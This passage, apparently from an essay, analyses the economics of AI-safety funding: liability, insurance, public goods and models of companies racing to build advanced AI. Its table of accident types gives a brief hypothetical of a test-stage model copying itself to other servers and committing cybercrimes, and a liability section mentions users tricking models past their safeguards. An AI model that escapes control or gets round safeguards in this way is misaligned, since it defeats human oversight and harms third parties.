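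Critics also question the need to build stronger models in order to study them. Nielsen accepts that developers may need advanced systems to learn how to align them. But he thinks this work will also lead to powerful systems that nobody has aligned, because small teams can often outperform frontier models a few years later. Safety researchers can also study fairly recent systems without starting a company, since open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. But as outsiders, they can't see or change how a developer trains its best model.

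Supporters got some of what they hoped for from Anthropic. The company reached the frontier and kept publishing safety research, enough for Delaney and Guest to review it alongside work from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also gave researchers another place to work. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after his team struggled to get computing power, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Without a safety-minded rival, he might have had to choose between staying at OpenAI and losing access to the strongest models.

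Critics can point out that Anthropic now spends billions of dollars on research computing but doesn't publish how much of it goes to safety. Its long-term computing contracts also give it a strong reason to keep releasing better models, since it will need revenue from customers to pay for those contracts.

Anthropic's influence on its rivals is the hardest part to judge, because a developer that adopts a similar safety policy may be copying Anthropic or responding to the same customers, employees and governments. Yet this influence could matter more than anything Anthropic does with its own models. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if an ordinary company builds it first and 8% if a careful one does. A careful company with a one-in-four chance of being first lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. If a year of safety research would also lower the risk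 by half a point, the company would cancel its benefit by bringing superintelligence forward by a year. But if it also persuades every rival to cut its risk from 10% to 9%, the total benefit is 1.25 points, enough to offset bringing superintelligence forward by two and a half years.

The lead in AI changes so often that Anthropic's models alone have probably sped up AI progress by only weeks or months. If that were Anthropic's only effect, its supporters would have the stronger argument. The critics' case depends on whether competition from Anthropic made other companies invest more or cut their safety work, and nobody can observe what those companies would have done without it. Neither case is a reason to donate to Anthropic now, because it already has more cash than it can quickly spend on chips.

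### Which projects are really neglected?

Almost anyone can call their AI project protective, so donors need a test that doesn't depend on the label. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses most of what the test requires. A capability is neglected if customers won't soon pay for it, companies wouldn't cut back their own work on it if a donor funded it, and developing it does little to improve general-purpose AI. Otherwise, the donor is mostly replacing commercial money or speeding up AI as a whole.

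| Project | Would customers soon pay for it? | Would it improve AI in general? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software-writing AI | Yes | Yes | Ordinary acceleration |
| Forecasts for investors | Yes | Slightly | Mostly replaces commercial money |
| Disease monitoring | Only in part | Very little | Neglected |
| Treaty checking | Not without a treaty | Very little | Neglected |
| AI that does safety research | In part | Probably a lot | Depends on the balance of benefit and speed |
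| A careful frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Acceleration, unless it makes other companies safer |

A project that improves AI in general can still be worth funding. Forethought suggests weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against what people could have done in the time lost. AI that does safety research is the hardest case, because the same system could probably do much of the capabilities research that Forethought wants to restrict.

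Two projects with the same name can also differ in whether the market would have funded them. A grant for "AI forecasting" might produce a system that predicts share prices, which banks would have paid for themselves, or one that warns governments when AI is about to become able to design a virus. Banks have little reason to buy that warning, and a government may not think of buying it until it is too late to be useful.

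## Why would firms spend too little on safety, and on which kinds?

A profit-maximising AI developer spends on safety until the last dollar saves it one dollar in lost customers, fines and lawsuits. If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, this would also be the right amount of safety spending for society.

But some harms are larger than any company can pay for. Suppose an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a safety measure lowers its chance by 1 in 10,000. The measure is worth $1 billion to society. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the measure is worth only $100 million to the company. If the measure costs $300 million, the company will turn it down, even though the benefit to society is more than three times the cost.

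Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for someone who can't pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electricity company that has $100 million in assets and could build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The company might build the plant even if society would be better off without it, and might then spend too little on running it safely.

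### How large is the gap?

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the two sides' costs as

**cost to society = x + p(x) × h**

**cost to the company = x + p(x) × min(y, h)**

Here x is spending on safety, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, h is the harm, y is what the company has to lose, and min(y, h) is the smaller of y and h. Each side wants the x that minimizes its own total.

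In an invented example, the harm is $10 trillion and the risk is 1% if the company spends nothing on safety. Spending $1 billion cuts the risk to half of 1%, spending $2 billion cuts it to a third of 1%, and so on.

| What the company can lose | What it spends on safety | Remaining risk | Harm prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $9 billion | 0.10% | $1 |
| $2.5 trillion | $4 billion | 0.20% | $4 |
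| $1 trillion | $2.2 billion | 0.32% | $10 |
| $100 billion | Nothing | 1% | $100 |

The last column follows from the company's rule. A company with $1 trillion at stake stops spending on safety when the next dollar would save it $1. Society has ten times as much at stake, so the same dollar would save society $10. An outside donor could get that return only if it bought the same measures and the company didn't cut its own safety budget in response.

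If a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its cash and buildings, so the amount it can lose includes all of these. That makes the biggest developers hard to bankrupt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether they could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. The paper presented Anthropic's survival as less certain in 2025, but by June 2026 the company had more than six times $20 billion in cash and short-term investments. The paper concludes that other problems distort the large developers' safety spending more than limited assets do. That conclusion seems right for a $20 billion accident but not for a $10 trillion one.

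### Safety knowledge as a public good

A company also has less reason to develop a safety method when its rivals would get most of the benefit. Suppose five equally large developers lose money to the same kind of fraud, and a new way of detecting it would save each of them $20 million. The method would cost $50 million to develop and save them $100 million in total. But a developer that paid for it alone and published it would lose $30 million, so each may wait for another to do it. If one developer had 60% of the market and 60% of the losses, it would save $60 million and have good reason to pay for the method itself.

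A published safety method like this one is a public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a study from Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) conclude that the knowledge produced by AI safety research is often a public good too. The computing power, money and specialist staff that the research needs are not, since two teams can't use the same chip at the same moment. Companies can also keep their findings secret for a while, and some safety methods are hard to share without also sharing ways to make AI more capable.

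Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the label might lead companies to invest less, if everyone expects them to pay the full cost and give their results away. It could also make safety seem like everyone's job, when a few companies and governments create most of the risk. Similarly, cleaning up a river benefits everyone downstream, but most people would still expect the factory that polluted it to pay.

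The best use of an extra dollar depends on how the work benefits other people. A mathematical method for proving that an AI system is safe needs to be discovered only once, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the teams most likely to find it. If a single careless developer could endanger everyone, helping that developer adopt existing methods may do more good than inventing better ones for companies that are already careful.

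Limited assets and free copying together weaken a firm's incentive to spend on safety more than either does alone. Suppose five developers could use the $300 million measure from the start of this section, and it lowered the risk at each by 1 in 10,000. It would be worth $5 billion to society, but still only $100 million to the company that paid for it.

### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain?

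Even for everyday accidents, companies' incentives can point in different directions. Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, in which a provider sells a language model to competing firms, uses the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the language model, measured in training examples.
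2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency can add safety training of its own, with examples that suit its business better.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Using the language model lowers an agency's costs, but accidents add to them. An agency's cost for each sale is

**a + b / N^β**

*N* is the amount of safety training, with the provider's examples given less weight because they are less relevant. With perfect training, the cost would be *a*. The parameter *b* sets how much accidents cost, and *β* sets how quickly training reduces that cost. If *β* is 1, doubling the training halves the cost of accidents. In the main version of the economic model, the agencies pay for all accidents, but the provider still has a reason to make its AI model safer because the agencies will then pay more for it.

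The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit because of business stealing. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, which let an agency take customers from its rivals. The size of the effect depends on how similar the products are, which Tsoy measures from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five agencies and a β of 1, Tsoy's formulas give these results:

| Similarity of the products | Agencies' target compared with the best for industry profit | Compared with the best for profit and consumers together |
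|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% higher | 3% lower |
| 0.8 | 91% higher | 9% higher |

So the agencies may be spending more than is best for themselves, but about the right amount once consumers are counted too. The last column measures only what consumers gain from buying the product, not any direct harm they suffer from accidents.

The provider may spend too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges by subscription and has half the bargaining power, so it gets half of what the agencies gain. If the benefit grows with the square root of the number of training examples, the provider will use only a quarter as many as would be best for the industry. The agencies would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each bargains alone.

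This shortfall doesn't always make the product less safe. As long as the agencies still add training, they make up the difference at a higher cost, so a subsidy to the provider would mostly replace what they were going to spend. If the agencies add nothing and the provider has little bargaining power, the product can end up less safe than would be best for the industry. A subsidy to the provider would then increase safety.

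Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy's model covers errors such as insults and unqualified advice, which cost companies money each time and become steadily rarer as developers add training data. Developers have no such data on a disaster that has never happened. The results are also theoretical, with no figures from real companies. They give good reason to doubt that competition always reduces safety spending, but they don't show that companies do enough to prevent an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

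### Which safety work do companies neglect?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sorts accidents by their size and by whether the victims are customers, and it gives examples for AI.

| | The victim is a customer | The victim is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a chatbot | A model reproduces a writer's copyrighted text |
| Rare, with damage above $100 million | A coding tool adds a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes |

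Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to prevent small, frequent accidents that hurt their customers. For example, banks and hospitals won't rely on a chatbot for important work if it makes up facts, so a developer that solved this problem would win a lot of business. A donor who funds this kind of safety work is therefore mostly paying for something companies already want.

Companies have much weaker reasons to prevent rare disasters that hurt other people. The victims can't take their business elsewhere, and preventing something unlikely rarely helps sell a product. A donor's money is therefore more likely to add to tail-risk safety work.

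Companies may also neglect exploratory research, whatever kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Developers have spent years refining how they train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more pleasant to use as well as safer. A completely new design that let engineers prove a system safe would be a much riskier investment, since it might fail, and rivals could copy it if it worked.

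Managers and founders have further reasons to put off tail-risk work. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years may never be blamed for a disaster in ten. A start-up that is losing money is more likely to close from falling behind its rivals than from a rare accident. Developers also share a reputation to some extent. If one company's disaster turned the public against AI, careful companies would lose customers too, so each has less to gain from being careful.

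The evidence that companies neglect tail risks is suggestive but not strong. The paper cites news reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, about as many experts wanted higher priority, but fewer wanted "much more". This is consistent with experts thinking that companies neglect catastrophes most, though the survey measured their opinions rather than company spending.

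### Making companies liable

If companies spend too little because other people bear the harm, an obvious remedy is to make the companies pay for it. The law can do this through strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, or through negligence, where it pays only if it wasn't careful enough.

Shavell finds that negligence can give a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a careful company owes no damages. In the $10 trillion example, suppose courts required $9 billion of safety spending. A company with a little over $2.5 trillion to lose would spend the full $9 billion to avoid liability, but only about $4 billion under strict liability. A company with $1 trillion to lose would still break the rule, because doing so would cost it about $5.3 billion in safety spending and expected damages, less than the $9 billion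 needed to comply.

A negligence rule works only if courts know how careful a developer should have been and victims can prove that it fell short. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this may be difficult when an AI agent acts on its own in ways that are hard to foresee. A developer might also blame a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. The paper argues that this defence should succeed only if the trick was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and blame anyone who got past them.

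Any doubt about whether victims will win weakens a company's reason to be careful. If there is only a 20% chance that the developer has to pay, the $1 billion safety measure is worth $20 million to it, not $100 million. This applies to small harms too, so even a very rich company may do too little about fraud if most victims can't show which company's model the swindler used.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, predicts that lawsuits over AI will take years and end in fines too small to matter to the largest companies. It therefore proposes making executives personally liable. No executive could pay for a $10 trillion disaster either, but one who might lose their own savings would probably ask more questions before releasing a model.

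There is also disagreement about whether the developer or the user should pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) favours putting more of the liability on developers as models become more independent, because users can then do less to prevent an accident. That makes sense for a model that plans and acts for days without supervision, but less so for one that a business has retrained and connected to its own equipment, since the developer may know nothing about the retraining or the equipment.

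### Making companies buy insurance

Insurance can help when a company has too little money to pay for an accident, because the company pays the premiums in advance. In Shavell's example, a person has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected cost is only $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. An insurer that can see how careful they are will lower the premium by $500 if they cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%.

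The law has to require this insurance, because someone with few assets has little reason to buy it. A person with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of harm spends 70% of the premium on damages they could not have paid.

The example below uses invented numbers to compare a start-up with a much larger developer. In the example, insurance starts to pay when the company's own money runs out, and premiums fall in line with the risk.

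| | Start-up with $1 billion to lose | Developer with $1 trillion to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | $20 billion | $10 trillion |
| Reduction in risk from a safety measure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value of the measure to society | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Value to the company without insurance | $1 million | $100 million |
| Value to the company with insurance | $20 million, with $19 billion of cover | $102 million, with $20 billion of cover |

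Insurance closes the whole gap for the start-up but almost none of it for the large developer, because nobody sells enough cover. US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses, roughly a ninth of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster.

Insurance can even make a company less careful if the insurer can't tell how careful it is. The company then pays the same premium whether or not it is careful, and the insurer pays for part of any accident. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but may not know how well the plant trains its staff. Similarly, an AI insurer could check that a developer had tested a new model for hacking ability, but would find it much harder to judge whether the testers had tried to find problems.

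Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, cites studies of environmental accidents in which companies with few assets took less care and an insurance requirement improved matters. For AI, the paper proposes a single specialised catastrophe insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. It could set safety standards and inspect its members. It could also pay for research that no single developer would fund, since it would benefit from fewer accidents at all of them. American car insurers already fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, though the paper notes that insurers seldom cooperate like this.

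For disasters too large to insure, the paper suggests that the government could charge developers a premium based on their risk and spend the money on safety. Because the company would pay before any disaster, the limit on its assets would matter much less. In the example at the start of this section, if the premium covered all the harm the company couldn't pay for, adopting the safety measure would save it the full $1 billion. But setting that premium would require detecting a change in risk of 1 in 10,000, which nobody can do yet.

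### Don't companies also miss out on the benefits of AI?

Critics of the case for funding safety can point out that companies also miss out on much of the benefit AI brings to others. Blomquist and colleagues note that some people regard AI technology itself as a global public good. A company that ignores some of the harm and some of the benefit might therefore end up close to the right decision.

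That can be true of the decision to release a product. Suppose a new AI system would bring society $50 billion of benefits and do $20 billion of expected harm. The developer would keep $10 billion of the benefits and pay for $2 billion of the harm. It would want to release the system, and society would be better off if it did.

The same developer can still make the wrong decision about safety. If a $2 billion measure would halve the harm, society would save $10 billion, but the developer would save only $1 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the measure. The $40 billion that other people gain from the product doesn't change this, because they gain it with or without the measure. The objection is much stronger against safety measures that delay a product or make it less useful. If this measure also cost users $12 billion of benefits, it would do more harm than good.

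Critics can also point out that unsafe products lose customers. In the simplest economic models, where buyers know how dangerous each product is, competition gives companies enough reason to make products safe for the people who buy them. That is a good argument against funding research on chatbots that make up facts. But competition doesn't protect people who never bought the product. It also can't close the gap between the harm from the largest disasters and what the company could lose, because that $1 trillion already includes the value of all its customers' business.

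Buyers also struggle to judge rare risks. Suppose one developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance. The first is a hundred times more dangerous, but it has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. A customer comparing the two companies' records would then see no difference.

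## How does racing change what firms spend on speed and on safety?

A developer's rivals also affect how much it spends on safety. Engineers, chips and time used to make a model safe can't be used to finish it sooner, and a company that finishes second may lose most of the customers. This pressure can make companies spend too much on research, as in an ordinary patent race, but in AI it can also make them move money from safety to speed.

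*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gave the first formal model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first very capable AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

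Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than d/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. It falls to 50% if e is 0.4, and to zero if e is 0.2 or less.

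Adding teams usually makes this race more dangerous, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can do harm too, since a leader will cut safety if it learns that a rival is close behind. But *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities improves welfare when the race is less decisive, meaning a small advantage doesn't settle who wins.

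### Does more money make developers more careful?

Armstrong's model does not include money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total budget is spread over more companies, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

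Their model also has a critical number of companies, above which each one expects to lose rather than gain if somebody achieves AGI, but races anyway. In an invented example, four equal companies race for a prize of $100 billion, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $60 billion. Each has a 25% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so it expects $17.5 billion from the prize and $18 billion in losses, a net loss of $0.5 billion. A company that dropped out would still expect to lose $18 billion if the danger stayed the same, so none gains by stopping alone, even though all four would be better off if they all stopped.

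UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (quoted in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). But these warnings don't show that the industry has passed the critical number, because an executive could think AGI is very dangerous and still expect the company to profit from it.

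Giving every company a bigger budget always brings AGI sooner. The critical number matters to investors because it determines whether the extra money also makes AGI more or less dangerous on arrival. If there are fewer companies than that number, they spend enough of the extra money on safety to make AGI less dangerous, but if there are more, AGI becomes more dangerous.

Suppose new investment brings AGI forward by a month, which means losing a month of outside safety research that would have lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points. If there are few companies and their own safety spending cuts the risk from 20% to 19.9% before counting the lost research, the investment lowers the risk by 0.06 points overall. If there are many companies and the risk instead rises to 20.1%, the investment raises it by 0.14 points overall. So an investor who says that a richer developer can afford to be more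 careful may be right, but only in a concentrated industry.

The argument is weaker for funding a new developer, because that adds a competitor. It also doesn't directly apply to buying shares in one existing company, since the model's result is about larger budgets for all of them. Nobody has measured the critical number, so investors can't check which case they are in.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the total budget is fixed. Anthropic, for example, has raised more than $140 billion, some of which investors would presumably have invested outside AI rather than in OpenAI. A real entrant can therefore increase total spending as well as the number of companies.

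Whether more competitors mean more danger depends on how the race works. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), models players who compete by doing something unsafe that kills everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, having two competitors instead of one creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. Companies have no safety budget to take money from. In the later model they do, which seems closer to AI, where the same chips can train a stronger model or test an existing one.

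### What is a month of delay worth?

Gan tries to measure how much racing speeds companies up. He applies the model behind the earlier arrival-date calculation to three companies, each of which chooses what share of its computing power to use for capabilities research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

Danger builds up over the period before AI surpasses human scientists. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet, and adding it up over the months gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is

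**P = 1 − e^(−H)**

The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers H. Delay gives researchers time to learn more about safety before AI reaches each level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to a dangerous system. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, so a month is worth about 0.083 after rounding. A month of delay would therefore cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

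A racing company ignores most of this benefit. It counts only the danger to its own business, and with three companies its own research causes only a third of the total hazard. Gan calls the ignored part the "hazard externality." The company also competes for a commercial prize, and arriving a month earlier improves its odds of winning. This is a form of business stealing, because it lowers the other companies' odds.

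With his numbers, arriving a month sooner is worth 0.0275 to a company, with 0.0025 coming from getting its money earlier and 0.025 from the better odds. The company counts only a third of the hazard, so it will accept a month of delay only if that lowers total hazard by at least three times 0.0275, or about 0.083.

If one rule sets the same share of computing for capabilities research at all three companies, they arrive together and none gains on the others. The rule is also set to reflect the danger to all three. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers H by as little as 0.0025. Under racing, each company spends half of its computing on capabilities research and the period lasts 18 months. Under the common rule, the share falls to 0.06% and the period lasts 69 months.

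Gan then calculates how much of the difference in risk comes from the contest. The result depends on whether he removes the contest before or after the hazard externality, because each makes the other worse. He also repeats the calculation for a less dangerous scenario, in which racing carries a 25% risk.

| | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
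| Part of the gap that closes if he takes away the contest before the externality | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if he takes it away afterwards | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

In the first scenario, removing only the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. If the companies counted all the danger from their own research, the risk would be 33%, and removing the contest would lower it to 6%. The contest matters a great deal in both scenarios, but in the safer one the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the gap on average.

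These inputs are assumptions, not estimates. The 75% risk and the 18 months both come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half their computing for research, then chooses how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model produces that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain the assumed speed, but it can't show that real companies race because of the contest.

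That explanation fails if AI is much safer than Gan assumes. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the companies don't settle on a 50% share, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%. He argues that his figure should be higher than these general estimates because it covers only development at full speed. The explanation still has a serious weakness for anyone who accepts the researchers' median.

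The 69-month delay is also hard to take literally. Computing power in the model would grow almost 3,000-fold over that time, even though companies would use almost none of it for research. Companies might well build fewer data centres if they couldn't use them to train better models. The common rule isn't necessarily best for society either, since it maximises the companies' joint payoff and leaves out their customers' gains and everyone else's losses. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best rule lowers the risk only from 75% to 47%.

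If we accept these assumptions, we can use the value of a month to estimate the harm from a dollar spent on capabilities. We estimated earlier that $1 million of extra computing brings a developer's final milestone forward by about four minutes at constant prices. If the other two companies don't react, this speedup raises the chance of catastrophe by about 6 in 10 million in the first scenario and 4 in 10 million in the second. If only 5% of the money is additional, the increases fall to about 3 and 2 in 100 million. These probabilities are tiny, but the catastrophe could affect billions of people.

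### Rules, pledges and audits

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the American president. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up a team to check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

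That omission is why the accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. A company that passes every audit still has a better chance of winning the prize if it arrives a month earlier, and it bears only part of the danger. Writing the four commitments into law would make them binding but leave the incentive to race unchanged. The accord can still make AI safer by improving safety work, although more safety work also leads the companies in the model to race somewhat faster.

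Each company would gain by breaking a voluntary promise to slow down. If one company in the first scenario kept the promise and cut its research share to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where competitors slow down in response to a convincing commitment. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and if the prize is small enough, rivals can speed up when one company slows down slightly.

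The number of companies also makes a large difference in Gan's model. With two, each uses 11% of its computing power for research and the risk is 53%. With four, each uses 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. Each company has its own computing power, so this result doesn't depend on dividing a fixed budget. But Gan assumes that adding a company leaves the total danger at any given speed unchanged. When he drops that assumption, companies can race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he tests.

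Companies could end the contest without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real companies are unlikely to publish everything, and any findings they kept secret would still give them a lead. The published findings would also reach foreign developers, which the model leaves out.

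### Could companies pause without a rule?

Companies in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it, but real companies can watch a rival and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or public institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is below the companies' maximum. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold, but once the more advanced one passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

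Sometimes the companies can keep to a safe pace without any outside authority. A company that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race a little past the threshold, then pause until safety or its rival catches up. When the companies are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause, then advance with safety once it catches up. If safety is too far behind, they would lose too much by waiting, so they keep racing.

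Fudenberg and Koh compare this pattern with endless racing. They summarise the danger as an effective hazard, λ, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the companies as it really is. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The results are:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace.
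- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pausing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer stable, but pausing is.

In the middle case, both companies would prefer the safe pace if they started out tied at the threshold. Neither can achieve this alone, because a company that slows down while its rival is determined to race gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Here, a credible promise or some communication could make a large difference without changing anyone's profits.

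Faster safety progress favours pausing because a company that limits capabilities to the pace of safety gives up less growth, but it doesn't always rule out racing. Suppose the disaster rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

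| Speed of safety, as a share of top development speed | Pausing is possible if danger per unit of gap is at least | Racing remains possible if it is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Almost 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In this example, fast enough safety progress rules out endless racing only if the danger per unit of gap is above 4. At 3, the companies may still race however fast safety advances, because a small gap carries little danger. At 6, speeding up safety from 50% to 90% rules out endless racing. At 2.5, the same change makes a safe pace possible where only racing was possible before.

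A grant that advanced safety might lower the danger directly and also make companies more willing to pause. The second effect would be largest if the grant were big enough to carry the industry past one of these cutoffs, and most grants are far too small for that. In the model, however, safety advances at the same speed whatever companies or donors do.

The model also assumes that everyone can see where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are, and none can be sure that the risk is zero below some threshold. A company that wants to keep going could always claim that its safety research has caught up.

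Secrecy makes pausing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies whose new models stay hidden until release, so a company can race in private and build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pausing is stable only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could let rivals find out sooner.

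This is consistent with Armstrong's finding that information can make a race more dangerous, because the effect depends on what the leader learns. A leader may cut safety if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it can slow down if it learns that the rival has really slowed down too. The White House Accord's auditors could therefore help companies pause if rivals could see their findings, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

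*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, also challenges the common argument that somebody else will build AI if we don't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, a company does best by pausing if its rival will pause too. Whether the real race resembles this middle case depends on how much danger the companies think they are in, so persuading executives of the danger might slow the race when appeals to their conscience would not.

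### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Competition can also make companies too slow to release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing a system shows whether it is safe, while private tests can be wrong. The first company to release wins more customers, but if the two systems are similar, its rival can wait and learn from the first release.

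In an invented example with two companies, releasing a system now would lose a company $500 million on average in the first year, because it would have to pay for any accidents. There is a 60% chance that the system is safe, in which case each company would earn $1 billion in the second year. A company that releases first therefore expects to make $100 million, while one that waits to see the results expects $600 million. If neither releases first, private testing gives each an expected $200 million. Each company would rather wait, although together they would expect to make $700 million if one released first and only $400 million if neither did.

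A larger first-mover advantage would push companies the other way. Choi and colleagues find that companies release too early when the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low. As that chance rises, they wait too long, and when it is high enough, they hold back just as they would if they were cooperating. Companies are more likely to release too early when their systems are more similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, so being first is worth more. In some cases, each company releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out.

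Even a company with no rivals can release a system at the wrong time. Choi and colleagues find that its timing matches what is best for society only if its share of the total harm equals its share of the total benefit. In the earlier example of a system with $50 billion of benefits and $20 billion of harm, the company received $10 billion of the benefits (20%) but paid for only $2 billion of the harm (10%). Such a company would tend to release too soon unless the law made it pay for $4 billion of the harm.

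All of this assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage. Companies can't withdraw open-weight models once they've released them, so waiting for a rival to discover the danger doesn't protect anyone from the rival's mistake.

### What people did in an artificial race

Experiments can test whether people respond to rivals as the models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants.

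In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds.

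The player who had moved further won 100 points, and tied players split them. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 90% group who played unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

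Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who liked risk would choose unsafe development more often, and the data didn't support that either.

The rules may partly explain the first result. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round game.

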